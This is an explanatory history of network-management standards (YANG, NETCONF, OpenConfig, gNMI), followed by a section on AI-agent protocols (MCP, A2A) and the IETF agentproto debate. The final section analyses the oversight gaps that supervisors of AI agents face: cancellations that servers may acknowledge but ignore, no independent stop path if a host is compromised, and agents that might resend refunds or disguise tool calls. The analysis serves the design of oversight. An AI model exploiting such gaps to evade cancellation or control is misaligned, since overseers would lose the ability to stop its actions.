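YANG is a language for data models, not a data model itself. As *YANG2UML* (2020) explains, it can describe settings, current state, operations and notifications. This invented example describes the ports on a switch:

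```
list port {
  key "name";
  leaf name      { type string; }
  leaf vlan      { type uint16 { range "1..4094"; } }
  leaf in-errors { type uint64; config false; }
}
```

The first two lines create a list of ports and identify each port by its name. The VLAN is a setting that must be a whole number from 1 to 4094. `config false` marks the error counter as state, so it won't appear in a saved configuration and a manager can't write to it. YANG can also express links between settings, such as a rule that a port's VLAN must exist elsewhere in the configuration. A device can then reject a draft that breaks the rule before the draft affects traffic.

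YANG met the workshop's request for a language that was easy for people to read and could describe structured data. It also lets one model extend another, so a general model can cover what all ports have in common while another adds settings for a particular type of port.

### Capabilities and deviations

A manager needs to know which protocol features and data models a device supports. When a NETCONF session opens, each side sends a `hello` message listing its capabilities. The device's list covers optional protocol features, such as the candidate datastore, and can also name its data models and their revision dates. In aradford's example, a Cisco switch lists validation and the ability to undo a request that contains an error, followed by many data models.

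One entry in that list includes `deviations=ned-switching-devs`. A deviation is a formal statement of how a device differs from a data model. Cisco's *Catalyst Programmability and Automation* says vendors may use deviations when a device can't implement a model as written or wasn't designed to. For the invented model above, a deviation could mark `in-errors` as not supported on a switch that doesn't count errors, or narrow the VLAN range for a switch that accepts only VLANs up to 1005.

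With SNMP, a manager often had to find such differences by trial and error. Deviations let software detect many of them in advance, provided the vendor declares them accurately. But they don't supply the missing function, so someone still has to find another way to do the job on that device.

### The same setting in two vendors' models

A host name, the name an operator gives a device, is one of the simplest settings, but Juniper and Cisco put it in different places, as the examples from Shafer and Enns and from aradford show. The table leaves out the labels that identify each vendor's model.

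| | Juniper | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Path | `configuration/system/host-name` | `native/hostname` |
| Content of the message | `<configuration><system><host-name>edge1</host-name></system></configuration>` | `<native><hostname>edge1</hostname></native>` |

A manager can send either message with NETCONF's `edit-config`, but its software must support both formats. A programmer could translate a host name between them with a short lookup table.

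VLANs are more difficult. Aradford's switch supported an IETF standard model for ports, but that model didn't include VLAN membership. To move a port to VLAN 30, aradford had to use Cisco's own model, which also names ports differently. The port named "GigabitEthernet1/0/10" in the standard model is named "1/0/10" in Cisco's, inside a section called "GigabitEthernet". NETCONF would have made the payroll change safer, but the operator would still have needed vendor-specific settings.

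In other cases the vendors organise whole features differently, so configurations can't be translated line by line. *INTA* (2025), which uses language models to convert configurations between vendors' formats, calls this the fundamental difficulty and says that translation requires experts who know both vendors' systems.

### Late standards and many options

Vendors wrote their own models partly because they had no standard ones to use. The IESG (2014) approved the standard model for ports on 27 January 2014, seven years after the first NETCONF standard. Another IESG (2014) notice shows that the standard model for basic system settings, including the host name, was still in its final review on 29 April. A vendor that added NETCONF to its routers in 2010 could not have waited for these. Once customers had written software that used the names in a vendor's model, neither side had much reason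 to switch to a standard model that covered less.

Optional features made it harder to write a single manager that worked with every device. The 2011 version of NETCONF defines eight optional capabilities. The only dependency among them is that confirmed commit requires the candidate datastore, so in theory a device could support any of 192 combinations. Real devices use far fewer, but a manager can't rely on a candidate datastore or confirmed commit being available. A version of NETCONF's own YANG description used by IETF (2013) tools defines both as optional features.

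A Cisco engineer had told a conference audience that NETCONF changes were now transactional on IOS XE, the operating system on many of the company's routers and switches. *NETCONF Transactional Consistency on Cisco IOS XE* (2017) describes a quick check of this claim on one virtual router that March, more than ten years after NETCONF became a standard. The router could undo a single faulty request, but its capability list included neither the candidate datastore nor confirmed commit, so it couldn't hold a draft configuration or apply a change provisionally.

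Cisco did add the missing features. In August 2019, Ytti (2019) reported in *netconf-yang feature candidate-datastore* that he had successfully used the candidate datastore on the same type of virtual router. But in slides describing the candidate datastore and confirmed commit on IOS XE, Cisco (2024) still recommended using only the running datastore "during this phase". An operator who followed that advice could not have used confirmed commit, which requires the candidate datastore.

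### The 2014 statement on writable MIB modules

Despite the workshop's advice, many IETF working groups kept writing MIB modules that could change settings. On 2 March 2014, the IESG (2014) encouraged groups to use NETCONF and YANG for configuration, especially in new work. It said they should write writable MIB modules only "in cases of clear utility and consensus" to configure equipment through SNMP, and only after consulting the IETF's management experts.

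This restricted writable modules without banning them, and it didn't apply to modules for monitoring. One group that had almost finished two writable modules kept them writable. The restriction may not have come sooner because there was no alternative. The IESG had approved the standard YANG model for ports, which models for many other technologies build on, only five weeks earlier.

The IETF's output shifted from MIB modules toward YANG over the next few years. Carpenter counted 152 active Internet-Drafts related to YANG in November 2019. The IETF had published only two RFCs with MIB modules in 2018, and none so far in 2019. Carpenter's verdict was "Game over." These counts show what people at the IETF chose to write, but they are weak evidence of what vendors built or operators used.

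### How much common control operators got

The IETF acknowledged in July 2014 that new management protocols take longer to deploy than others, because most devices have to support them first. It also saw growing interest, citing the more than 100 YANG models in OpenDaylight, an open-source network control project.

*Toward Building a Semantic Network Inventory for Model-Driven Telemetry* (2024) counted the models on three devices from different vendors. The Cisco device, an IOS XRv 9000 virtual router, supported 104 standard models and 817 proprietary ones, and declared 23 deviations. The three devices had only 11 standard models in common. The sample is very small and models vary widely in size, so these counts don't show what share of an operator's work the standard models could cover. But a manager that used only the 11 shared models would clearly have had little to work with.

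Operators describe the same imbalance. In March 2025, Mikael Abrahamsson wrote on the NANOG (2025) mailing list, which many network operators read, that the proprietary YANG models of Juniper, Nokia and Cisco's larger routers covered everything an operator could configure. Standard models would always cover only a subset, though this might be enough for some purposes. By this account, NETCONF and YANG had largely solved the problem of incomplete coverage that sent operators back to the command line, but mainly for operators willing to write separate software for each vendor.

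Boucadair (2023), of the French operator Orange, reached a similar view in the unfinished draft *RFC 3535, 20 Years Later*. The draft reports that vendors have not widely implemented the IETF's models for individual devices, and that many of the IETF's NETCONF tools lack wide support. Boucadair proposed a profile, a short list of the features that matter most to operators, to give vendors a clearer target. The draft also describes the models as fragmented, because OpenConfig, a group led by network operators, had produced its own models for many of the same functions.

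## Large network operators write their own models, 2014 to 2026

Google had spent years developing its own models of network equipment, which used no vendor's names. In June 2014 Bikash Koley, who managed its network architecture, announced that Google would publish them. Light Reading's *Google to Open Key Network Models for Industry Comment, Standardization* (2014) quotes him as saying that Google needed other large operators to join in if there was "any hope of having a common description for networks and equipment". By October, engineers from Google, Microsoft, AT&T and BT had started OpenConfig.

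Koley had expected to take the models to the IETF first, and had found YANG bulky compared with Google's own data format. OpenConfig adopted YANG anyway, but did most of its work outside the IETF. In an FAQ, OpenConfig (2014) calls standardisation "a relatively lengthy process" and proposes to have vendors implement the models first, so that later standards could draw on the experience. The complaint was fair, given how long the IETF had taken over its standard model for ports.

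The group also objected to vendors' role in writing the standards. In a guide for prospective members, OpenConfig (2015) argues that much vendor-driven work starts from what vendors have already built, or tries to expose every feature whether or not operators use it. OpenConfig's members still took an active part in IETF working groups and published some of their models there.

### How OpenConfig agrees on a model

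OpenConfig began with no board, elections or bylaws. Google organised weekly meetings and paid for the code hosting. Participants needed their employer's full support and had to be closely involved in running or designing its network. They agreed to keep discussions within the group until everyone was ready to publish, so that operators could settle on a common view. At the IETF, by contrast, people take part as individuals and discuss proposals on public mailing lists.

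The process later became more open. Vendors and open-source projects were adding their own fields to the models, and OpenConfig wanted to bring the useful ones into the common set. *Contributions to OpenConfig* (robjs, aashaikh and chris_luke, 2018) describes a process in which anyone can propose a change in the public code repository, preferably of fewer than 500 lines. Automated checks test its style, the discussion is public, and a core group of operators decides whether to accept it.

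OpenConfig considers a feature only after two vendors have implemented it. Unlike the IETF's rules, this largely prevents the publication of models that nobody has built. But a feature offered by only one vendor stays in that vendor's private extension, however many customers rely on it. Contributors must also sign Google's licence agreement. According to robjs and colleagues, this is because Google administers the project, and the requirement gives no member special rights.

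### Buying power

The 2015 guide asks members to push their vendors to support the models, and says OpenConfig will do better when it can show vendors that it represents more of their customers. Combining the members' requirements also gave vendors one list to meet instead of a dozen. Slides from a NANOG (2015) meeting list 11 participating companies, and Shaikh (2017) lists 19 in *OpenConfig*. OpenConfig's *Working group participants* now lists 30, including Amazon Web Services, Alibaba and Telefonica.

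Vendors' accounts suggest the pressure worked. Cisco attributes vendors' support for outside models partly to "pressure from customers" and partly to their interest in working with the wider industry. Nokia says its OpenConfig support helps it stand out with network operators. Both companies were promoting their products, but neither had much reason to invent customer pressure.

OpenConfig's members had weaker buying power than cable operators had through CableLabs, which could keep an uncertified modem out of the shops. A router maker could support only some of OpenConfig's models, or ignore them all and still sell to everyone outside the group. Cisco also points out that vendors can add their own extensions.

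### Get, set and subscribe

OpenConfig's protocol for reading and changing devices is the gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI), named after gRPC, Google's open-source system for calling functions on another computer. *gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI)* (Borman, Hines and colleagues, 2023) aims for a single service that handles both configuration and monitoring, so that a vendor has to build only one. Every session must be encrypted, and each side must verify the other's certificate. After an initial exchange to establish which models the device supports, the manager can use three main operations.

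*Get* returns a snapshot of the requested values. It suits small amounts of data, such as part of a configuration.

A *Set* request changes the device's settings. It can delete some settings, replace whole sections and update individual values, and the device must apply all of these changes or none. When a manager updates a section, the settings it leaves out stay as they were, but when it replaces the section, the device deletes those settings or returns them to their defaults. A manager that sends an incomplete replacement can therefore wipe out settings by mistake.

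A set request covers only one device. To move the two payroll computers to VLAN 11, the manager would still send separate requests to switches A and B. Unlike NETCONF, the 2023 specification has no provisional change with a timer, although it allows extensions. If the change failed on B, the manager would have to restore A's old setting itself.

With *Subscribe*, the manager can ask the device to send data once, to send it on each request over the same connection, or to keep sending it. A device that keeps sending data can report a value at fixed intervals or only when it changes. The manager can also ask for a heartbeat, which periodically repeats an unchanged value to show that the device is still reporting it.

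gNMI also has a way around incomplete models. A manager can put a vendor's typed commands, as plain text, in the same set request as OpenConfig settings, and the device must still accept or reject everything together. An operator whose last ten settings exist only as commands can therefore keep one connection and one transaction. Its staff still have to know the commands.

### Operational commands

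SNMP's designers had avoided commands, turning even a restart into a variable for the manager to set. OpenConfig brought commands back in the gRPC Network Operations Interface (gNOI), a companion to gNMI. On Nokia routers, a manager can use gNOI to test whether another machine is reachable, trace the path to that machine, switch to a backup control processor, and start, check or cancel a reboot. According to Nokia's *gNOI*, installing new software takes three commands: install, activate and verify. As in NETCONF, the manager sends something to the device in one step and puts it into use in another.

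gNOI can also reset a device to its factory state, with options such as overwriting stored data with zeros. If the manager requests an option that the device doesn't support, the device returns an error, according to Nokia, so the manager doesn't wrongly assume that the data is gone. Support is uneven here too, since Juniper's *gNOI Services Overview* says that its devices offer only a subset of the commands.

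### Streaming compared with polling

Suppose an operator has 1,000 switches with 48 ports each and wants to know when a port fails. A simple SNMP manager requests one port's state at a time, which takes 49 requests and 49 replies per switch, or 98,000 messages for the whole network. SNMP's later bulk request can fetch all 48 states in one exchange if they fit in one reply, which reduces the total to 2,000 messages. With gNMI, the manager subscribes once to each switch and receives 48,000 starting values in total. After that it receives only changes, and the figures in the table are based on ten changes per switch per day.

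| Method | Messages per day | Average delay in learning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SNMP, one port at a time, every 5 minutes | 28.2 million | 2.5 minutes |
| SNMP bulk requests, every 5 minutes | 576,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| SNMP bulk requests, every 10 seconds | 17.3 million | 5 seconds |
| gNMI, on change | 10,000 | Only the time the switch takes to notice and report it |

The saving is much smaller for traffic counters, which change constantly. If each switch sends its 48 counters in one message every ten seconds, the network produces 8.6 million messages a day. Bulk polling at the same rate would produce twice as many, because each of those messages would also need a request. Heartbeats add traffic too, since repeating every port's state once an hour means sending 1.15 million values a day.

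SNMP traps could also report a failure immediately, but they could get lost. gNMI's connection resends lost data, and the manager can detect when the connection breaks. If the manager can't keep up, the device may still skip intermediate values and send only the latest, with a count of how many it skipped.

Streaming took time to become usable. In June 2015, the NANOG slides described it as past the idea stage but "far from a final product", with several vendors' versions available for experiments.

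### The dispute between OpenConfig and the IETF

OpenConfig's clearest advantage is speed. The IETF published an extension to the IS-IS routing protocol in December 2019 and expected to publish the matching data model about five years later, according to *An Update of Operators Requirements on Network Management Protocols and Modelling* (Boucadair, 2025), an IETF draft written by operators. In the meantime, anyone who wanted to configure the extension had to use a vendor's model or type commands.

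The IETF was also slow to standardise streaming. Its own method, YANG-Push, arrived so late that vendors had already turned to alternatives such as gNMI. Google engineers brought gNMI to the IETF in *gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI)* (Shakir, Hines and colleagues, 2018), but they kept the authoritative text elsewhere, and the IETF never took it further. In a later version of the operators' draft, Boucadair, Contreras and colleagues (2026) complain that gNMI now behaves differently across vendors' operating systems. They blame the lack of a standard, particularly for the labels that show where data came from and what it means.

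The IETF's best argument is that anyone can review its work. A vendor, a university or a small operator can read a draft and object before publication, and the specialists who designed a routing protocol can check its data model. OpenConfig's members at first agreed on designs in private, which gave outsiders less chance to influence them. OpenConfig's supporters can reply that two working implementations improve a model more than another round of comments does, and that the group's discussions have since become public.

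The two groups also handle incompatible changes differently. OpenConfig allows them and signals them by changing the first number of the version. This lets it correct a poor design, but an operator's software may stop working after an upgrade. The IETF's rules for YANG forbid most incompatible changes to a published module. This protects existing software, but mistakes last longer and each update needs a new RFC.

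At an IAB workshop in December 2024, Deutsche Telekom, an OpenConfig participant, described OpenConfig's device models as short of features and stability, and the IETF's service models as stable and in good condition (Hardaker and Dhody, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on the Next Era of Network Management*). A device model describes a single router, while a service model describes what a customer buys, such as a private network between offices. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the IETF's device models, which few vendors implement, are better than OpenConfig's.

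OpenConfig mainly represents very large operators. Its 30 participants are mostly telephone and cable companies, cloud providers and big Internet firms. OpenConfig's *Data models* says that the models concentrate on the features operators use most, and a hospital or a small regional provider may need different ones. The IETF doesn't represent small operators well either. They can join its discussions freely, but probably few can spare an engineer to take part for years.

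### Operators caught between the two

OpenConfig's list of questions in 2014 already included whether vendors might have to implement several models for the same thing. OpenConfig answered that it would work with standards bodies towards convergence, but would write its own models where theirs didn't meet operators' needs. Ten years later, participants at the IAB workshop called support for IETF, OpenConfig and vendor models an "unavoidable reality". Developers had to map the common models onto each device's internal settings, and some settings had no equivalent.

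Proprietary models also remained far more numerous than standard ones. Boucadair and colleagues cite a catalogue with 13,661 proprietary YANG modules and 991 standard ones, a ratio of almost 14 to 1. These figures don't measure how often operators use each module, but they show how much vendors have kept outside the standards. In the draft, Boucadair and colleagues also partly blame operators, who treated their own management methods as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share them.

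Even common monitoring data took work to use. Some of the draft's contributors asked a group of operators whether it took minutes, hours, days or weeks to go from subscribing to YANG data to having it available, and everyone answered days or weeks.

OpenConfig gave large operators a practical alternative. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) describes both NETCONF with YANG and OpenConfig with gNMI as mature ways to configure a network. But operators didn't get one set of models that every vendor supported.

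### Twenty years after the 2002 workshop

The October 2025 version of the operators' draft reviews each of the fourteen requirements from 2002. It lists a standard solution for seven, including separate access to settings and statistics, saving and restoring configurations, and transactions across several devices. It leaves four, such as checking access lists for consistency, to individual products or deployments. Ease of use is still an open requirement, and the growing number of protocols and extensions has made it harder to meet. Configuring the network as a whole is only partly solved, because the protocols exist but more data models are needed. The draft is inconsistent on the last requirement, a common structure for operators' configuration databases. It is listed in the detailed text as covered by current products, but marked in the summary table as still applicable.

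This assessment is generous, since a standard solution helps only operators whose equipment supports it. NETCONF's transactions across devices rely on confirmed commit, which is optional. Elsewhere in the draft, Boucadair acknowledges that the IETF published some solutions without any known implementation. Schema mount, a way of combining YANG models, allegedly has only one implementation because it is so complex.

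The IETF followed the 2002 workshop's advice to develop configuration standards. But it didn't form the two groups the workshop had wanted to investigate why SNMP and its MIB modules didn't meet all of operators' monitoring needs. This may help explain why operators consider YANG easy enough to use for configuration but not yet for monitoring.

The working group was still revising the draft in 2026. The 6 May version leaves out the review of the 2002 requirements and concentrates on new ones.

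### What operators still want

The IAB held its second workshop online from 3 to 5 December 2024 and published the final report as an RFC in May 2026. In a survey before the workshop, the most popular configuration tools were typed commands and Ansible, an open-source program for automating changes. NETCONF was the preferred configuration protocol. For monitoring, respondents widely used SNMP and Prometheus, an open-source system for collecting measurements. Many operators evidently still use SNMP, although OpenConfig's website urges them to "Retire SNMP!"

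Participants asked for open-source reference implementations, better documentation from vendors, and interoperability tests that use real data. They also wanted simple tools for smaller networks with tight budgets. One suggestion was a program outside the device that translates IETF models into a vendor's own, so that the vendor wouldn't have to. Hardaker and Dhody report the discussions without checking the claims or treating them as a consensus, so the list is better evidence that participants were frustrated than that their suggestions would work.

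The October 2025 draft turns similar complaints into 24 new requirements. Operators rate 16 of them as "strong", including faster updates to models, fewer overlapping models, better client software and more working code. Because so many are rated "strong", the list is little help to the IETF in deciding what to do first. The requirement covering independent compliance testing is rated only "nice to have", though the draft's notes on priorities mention it again. That rating is surprisingly low, given how much certification helped cable operators.

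### One radio cell under several names

Common formats don't guarantee that software can tell when two systems are describing the same thing. *Semantic Network Management* (Martins, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Ericsson, gives the example of a mobile operator that wants to know which customers are affected by an alarm on a radio cell. The alarm identifies the cell by a name from 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks. The system that maps the network's structure has its own identifier for the cell. It also stores the 3GPP name, but no published schema specifies that the two records describe the same cell. The operator also has to use further systems to link the cell to a service and the service to a customer.

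Engineers have usually dealt with this by reading the documentation and writing code to match the records. To test how much of this work software could do from the schemas alone, the researchers generated data for an artificial 5G network in the formats of real standards and products. The data contained 12 links between systems that no message stated. Software couldn't derive any of them from the schemas, which declared only 7 of the 34 steps needed to follow the links.

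The researchers then gave AI agents 72 diagnostic tasks, each attempted twice. The agents used either the standard interfaces or a database to which the researchers had added the missing links. On the larger of two test networks, an agent running GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts through the standard interfaces and in every attempt with the linked database. Its score on customer impact rose from 52 to 100 per cent, and the whole difference came from following connections between systems. In a typical failure, it found only one of the two nationwide services on a faulty cell, and so missed a customer who used only the other.

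The older GPT-4.1 improved from 18 to 30 per cent, but still solved none of the customer-impact tasks. On the smaller network, GPT-5.6-sol scored almost the same without the links (86 per cent) as with them (88 per cent). A capable model can apparently work out many of the connections itself when there is little data to search.

The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the links from that of the database's more powerful query language, and a real network with several vendors would have messier data. Creating the links also required knowledge of the systems. The researchers wrote matching rules and 70 additional statements by hand, including one that relates a speed limit in a customer's order to the corresponding 3GPP setting.

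## Protocols for AI agents to communicate, and the dispute over who should standardise them, 2024 to 2026

Companies that sell AI agents agreed on common ways to exchange work much faster than router makers agreed on settings. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one AI agent hand work to another. By August 2026 both had moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic, Google and their competitors help to fund. Each protocol includes a few functions that someone supervising AI agents could use, though neither is mainly about oversight.

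### What MCP and A2A carry

With MCP, the host that runs an AI agent connects to servers that each offer one or more tools. The host requests a list of each server's tools. To call a tool, it sends the server the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns a result. In the refund example, MCP would carry the request to pay $400 and the payment system's response.

The fifth and current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Under the previous version, a host first opened a session, and its later requests had to go to the same copy of the server or to one that shared its stored sessions. In the new version, each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes a busy server much easier to run.

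Requests sent over the web must now also name the operation and the tool in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. A company that routes all its MCP traffic through its own gateway could use the header to block a particular tool. An AI agent can't easily disguise the call, because servers reject requests whose header and contents don't match.

A2A connects AI agents that may belong to different companies. Each agent publishes a card at a fixed web address, listing what it can do and how to log in. Another agent, the client, can then send it a message. The remote agent either answers directly or creates a task with a number, a status and eventually results. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client sees its card and the task's progress but not its model, memory, tools or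 plan.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organisations. IBM merged its own rival protocol into A2A that August. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. According to Ghumare, it made almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, wrong in its details.

### What an overseer can use

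| Function | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| See how a job is going | Five states, through an optional extension called Tasks | Nine states, including "rejected" and "authorisation required" |
| Learn of changes | Ask repeatedly, or subscribe | Ask repeatedly, keep a connection open, or receive messages at a web address |
| Get a person's approval | The tool's server can send a question for the user | The remote AI agent can wait for input |
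| Cancel a job | The host can ask the server to cancel | The client can ask the remote AI agent to cancel |
| Pause a running job on command | No | No |

In MCP, a server that receives a request to delete three files can reply with the question "Delete 3 files?" instead of a result. The host shows the question to the user, then resends the original request with the answer attached. Servers may send questions only while handling a request, so that users don't get unprompted questions.

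However, the server decides which actions need a question. A shop that wants a person to approve every refund over $100 can't rely on the payment company's server to ask. The answer in this example is also just true or false, which doesn't show who gave it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *CHAP* describes the proposed Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, which would be used alongside MCP to record approvals, overrides and handoffs so that others could check them later. The IETF's January 2026 post on agent communication raises the possibility that standard approval requests would lead to "prompt fatigue" among users who are asked too many questions.

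MCP's maintainers are phasing out its logging function in favour of OpenTelemetry, an open-source system that many companies already use to record what their software does. They have also standardised the names of the fields that connect one step to the next, so an operator can follow a tool call from the host through the MCP server to the systems behind it. OpenTelemetry seems a good choice, since administrators adopted Redfish partly because it worked with tools they knew.

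An earlier version of MCP's Tasks feature let a host request a list of tasks from a server. The maintainers removed that command when MCP dropped sessions, because without them a server can't safely determine which tasks to show to whom. A supervisor now needs each task's ID, which someone must have saved.

### One cancelled task

Suppose the shop's AI agent sends 500 refunds to a payment company's MCP server in one tool call. A supervisor notices the amounts are wrong and tells the host to cancel. The table follows the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*.

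| What the shop's host does | What the payment server must do | What the server is free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the refund tool | If it creates a task, make sure the host can look it up straight away | Decide whether to create a task at all |
| Asks for the task's status | Report "working" | Limit a host that asks too often |
| Sends `tasks/cancel` | Acknowledge the request | Go on paying refunds |
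| Asks for the status again | Report the current status | Show "working" for a while longer, then "completed" if it finished the job first |

The specification calls cancellation "cooperative" and lets the server decide "whether and when to honor it". This is reasonable because the payment company may already have passed the refunds to a bank, and a protocol can't oblige it to recall them. But a server could acknowledge every cancellation, never stop anything, and still comply with the specification.

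Even after a successful cancellation, the supervisor still has to find out what the task did. A cancelled task has no field for results, only an optional text message, so the shop may not learn how many of the 500 refunds went out. The host may also delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation request, without checking what happened. That is fine for a weather query, but for refunds a careful supervisor would keep the task number and check the task again, just as a server owner reads the power state after sending a power-off command.

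A2A offers a little more feedback, because a client that tries to cancel a finished task gets an error showing that the request came too late. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for cancelling A2A tasks on its service, says clients should expect no more updates about the task, but only "if supported". Even if the updates ended, that wouldn't prove the work had stopped.

In both protocols, the party that cancels a job is normally the one that requested it. The supervisor therefore has to go through the shop's host. If the host is faulty or an attacker controls it, neither protocol gives the supervisor a separate way to intervene. Cancelling the refunds also leaves the AI agent running, and it might well send the same refunds again.

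### Why vendors agreed on communication

If 20 companies sell AI agents and 500 sell tools, connecting every agent to every tool separately takes 10,000 pieces of software. With a common protocol it takes 520. Each tool maker can then reach the customers of all 20 agents, and each agent maker gets 500 tools without having to connect them itself. Thaler and Aboba found that adoption is easiest when, as here, both sides share the work and the benefits.

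Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries in July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems account for many such downloads, and products that share a library aren't independent implementations, so the figure is better evidence of MCP's popularity than of how well different companies' versions work together. The project's testing rules are more encouraging, because a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the official conformance tests cover it. This requirement is stricter than the IETF's rule for Proposed Standards.

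Vendors gain much less from outside control of their agents. A common stop command gives an AI agent's maker no extra tools, and a full set of common controls would put it in the same position as the router makers, doing work that mainly benefits its customers. Firms that sell gateways and monitoring products would also gain, because they want their products to work with every AI agent.

Some control functions help both sides, and these have spread with the protocols. Cancellation can stop a server from computing a result nobody wants any more, and approval requests can prevent customer complaints to the tool maker. Vendors may also accept controls that help them sell to cautious buyers such as banks. So functions for managing a particular job will probably become common well before functions for managing the agent itself.

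MCP's own plans fit this pattern. Its *Agents Charter*, dated 4 August 2026, sets up a working group led by employees of AWS and Microsoft. The group's main job is to finish Tasks and make it part of the core protocol. The charter excludes what happens inside a host, including planning, memory and the choice of model. OWASP's Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, both from 2026, put their hooks inside the host.

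### The road to the IETF

Supporters of an IETF standard held informal meetings in Madrid and Montreal in 2025. The Montreal meeting drew 125 people in the room and about as many online. A BoF called CATALIST followed in Shenzhen in March 2026. The IETF holds BoFs to discuss whether it needs a new working group. In *AI Protocols*, slides for that meeting, Jennings (2026) proposed work on sessions, on keeping humans in the loop and on access tokens with limited powers. The supporters then asked for a second BoF, agentproto, to form a working group.

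*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the request for that meeting, lists nine proponents. Three worked for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile. The ninth, Jonathan Rosenberg, gave a personal address. Six of the nine worked for makers of network equipment, and none gave an address at Anthropic or Google. The proponents knew a great deal about Internet protocols, and according to the request, several had worked closely with the open-source projects. But their employers had no control over whether MCP and A2A would use the result.

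The proponents wanted to add a new session layer underneath MCP and A2A, not to replace either protocol. The IETF could hardly have taken over the two protocols anyway unless their owners gave up control. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), the slides for the meeting, argue that the existing ways of carrying messages can't handle a long job that involves several AI agents, voice, text and large files.

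In one example, several AI agents are booking a business trip when the traveller asks them to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right agent, perhaps through two others, and arrive before any large file already being sent. In another example from the slides, a traveller drops one of three cities halfway through. The agents then have to work out which flights they have booked, whether anyone has paid and whether refunds are due. With a session layer, the agents could tell which bookings belong together, but the draft charter doesn't specify what happens to work in progress when a session ends.

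### The meeting of 23 July 2026

The agentproto BoF took place in Vienna and ended with eight shows of hands. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for products to work together clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
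| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The votes were not binding, and the IETF did not create a working group at the meeting. The minutes are a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI program from other people's notes, so some speakers' names may be wrong.

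Participants evidently wanted a group but not this plan, and several speakers asked for something smaller. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against confusing "correct" with "complete". Some people who voted against the scope may have objected only because they thought something was missing.

The last row probably matters most for the plan's prospects. Forty-two people offered to build something, while more than three times as many offered to write or review documents. Forty-two is still a lot of potential implementers, and SNMP started with far fewer. But the count doesn't show whether any of them worked on the AI agents and tools that people already use.

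### Objections and replies

Santosh Pallagatti asked why MCP and A2A developers, whose protocols already handled sessions and context on a large scale, would rebuild them on an IETF layer. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already gives AI agents working towards the same goal a shared context number. Maxwell Gerber added that the next version of MCP was about to remove sessions, which it did five days later.

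Rosenberg replied that a new protocol was needed because MCP had difficulty combining sessions with large-scale operation. That may be true for voice calls and jobs that last for days. For ordinary tool calls, though, MCP's maintainers had tried sessions and decided they weren't worth the trouble. They now recommend that a server give the model a number identifying, for example, a shopping basket, which the model passes back in later calls.

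Several others liked Ted Hardie's proposal that the group drop the idea of a session layer and define how to pass context from one party to another, including between companies. Hardie thought this would help MCP and A2A developers see the work as an addition to their protocols. Brian Trammell wanted to standardise even less, perhaps only an identifier that travels with the work and some simple rules for passing it on. Trammell's version looks most likely to succeed, because existing products could adopt it without much rebuilding and SNMP's small scope helped it spread. But it would do less for anyone who wants to pause or stop an AI agent. Richard Barnes doubted that pausing belonged in a protocol at all, noting that well-known protocols, such as those for web pages and email, have no way to pause and resume.

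Others complained that nobody had defined "agent". Mike Blanche called the term very unclear, and Muhammad Jadoon wanted a definition before any discussion of problems. Lionel Morand of Huawei answered that one of the group's drafts would provide one. The lack of a definition needn't stop the work, since the committee that chose SNMP in 1988 also had no agreed idea of what managing the Internet involved. A definition would matter more for a stop command, which could apply to a model, a host, a task or every AI agent that has taken over part of the task.

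The proponents mainly argued that the market would fragment without shared work. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages, and developers writing custom code to connect them. Grace Rachmany replied that this could also be early experimentation. The technology journalist Mary Branscombe made a similar point that October in *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026), which attributes the growing number of protocols partly to experimentation that will die back and partly to large vendors wanting to define the directories where AI agents find services. Stephen Farrell proposed that the IETF wait for others to show that something worked and then fill the gaps. Waiting has drawbacks, as the IETF's late arrival in streaming shows, but running code settled the choice of SNMP in 1988.

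The question of how to revoke an AI agent's access got the least satisfactory answer. Pamela Dingle observed that it is easy to start a session and hard to revoke one, especially if the AI agent can no longer be reached. Naveed Ihsanullah asked who would be responsible for an AI agent's actions after its session had ended and its credentials had expired. The minutes record no direct reply to either speaker. The draft charter proposes giving AI agents identities separate from their users', so that a company could withdraw an AI agent's access without locking out the user, but it leaves identities and permissions to other IETF groups.

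### Authorisation and behaviour go elsewhere

Suresh Krishnan of Cisco told the meeting that rules about what an AI agent may do, and the means of communicating them, belonged in the IETF's OAuth group. OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. Another group, WIMSE, deals with how programs prove their identity. The draft charter also excludes AI agents' decisions and plans, and "behavioral security", such as preventing a model from making things up, except that a protocol may include a step for the user to confirm an action.

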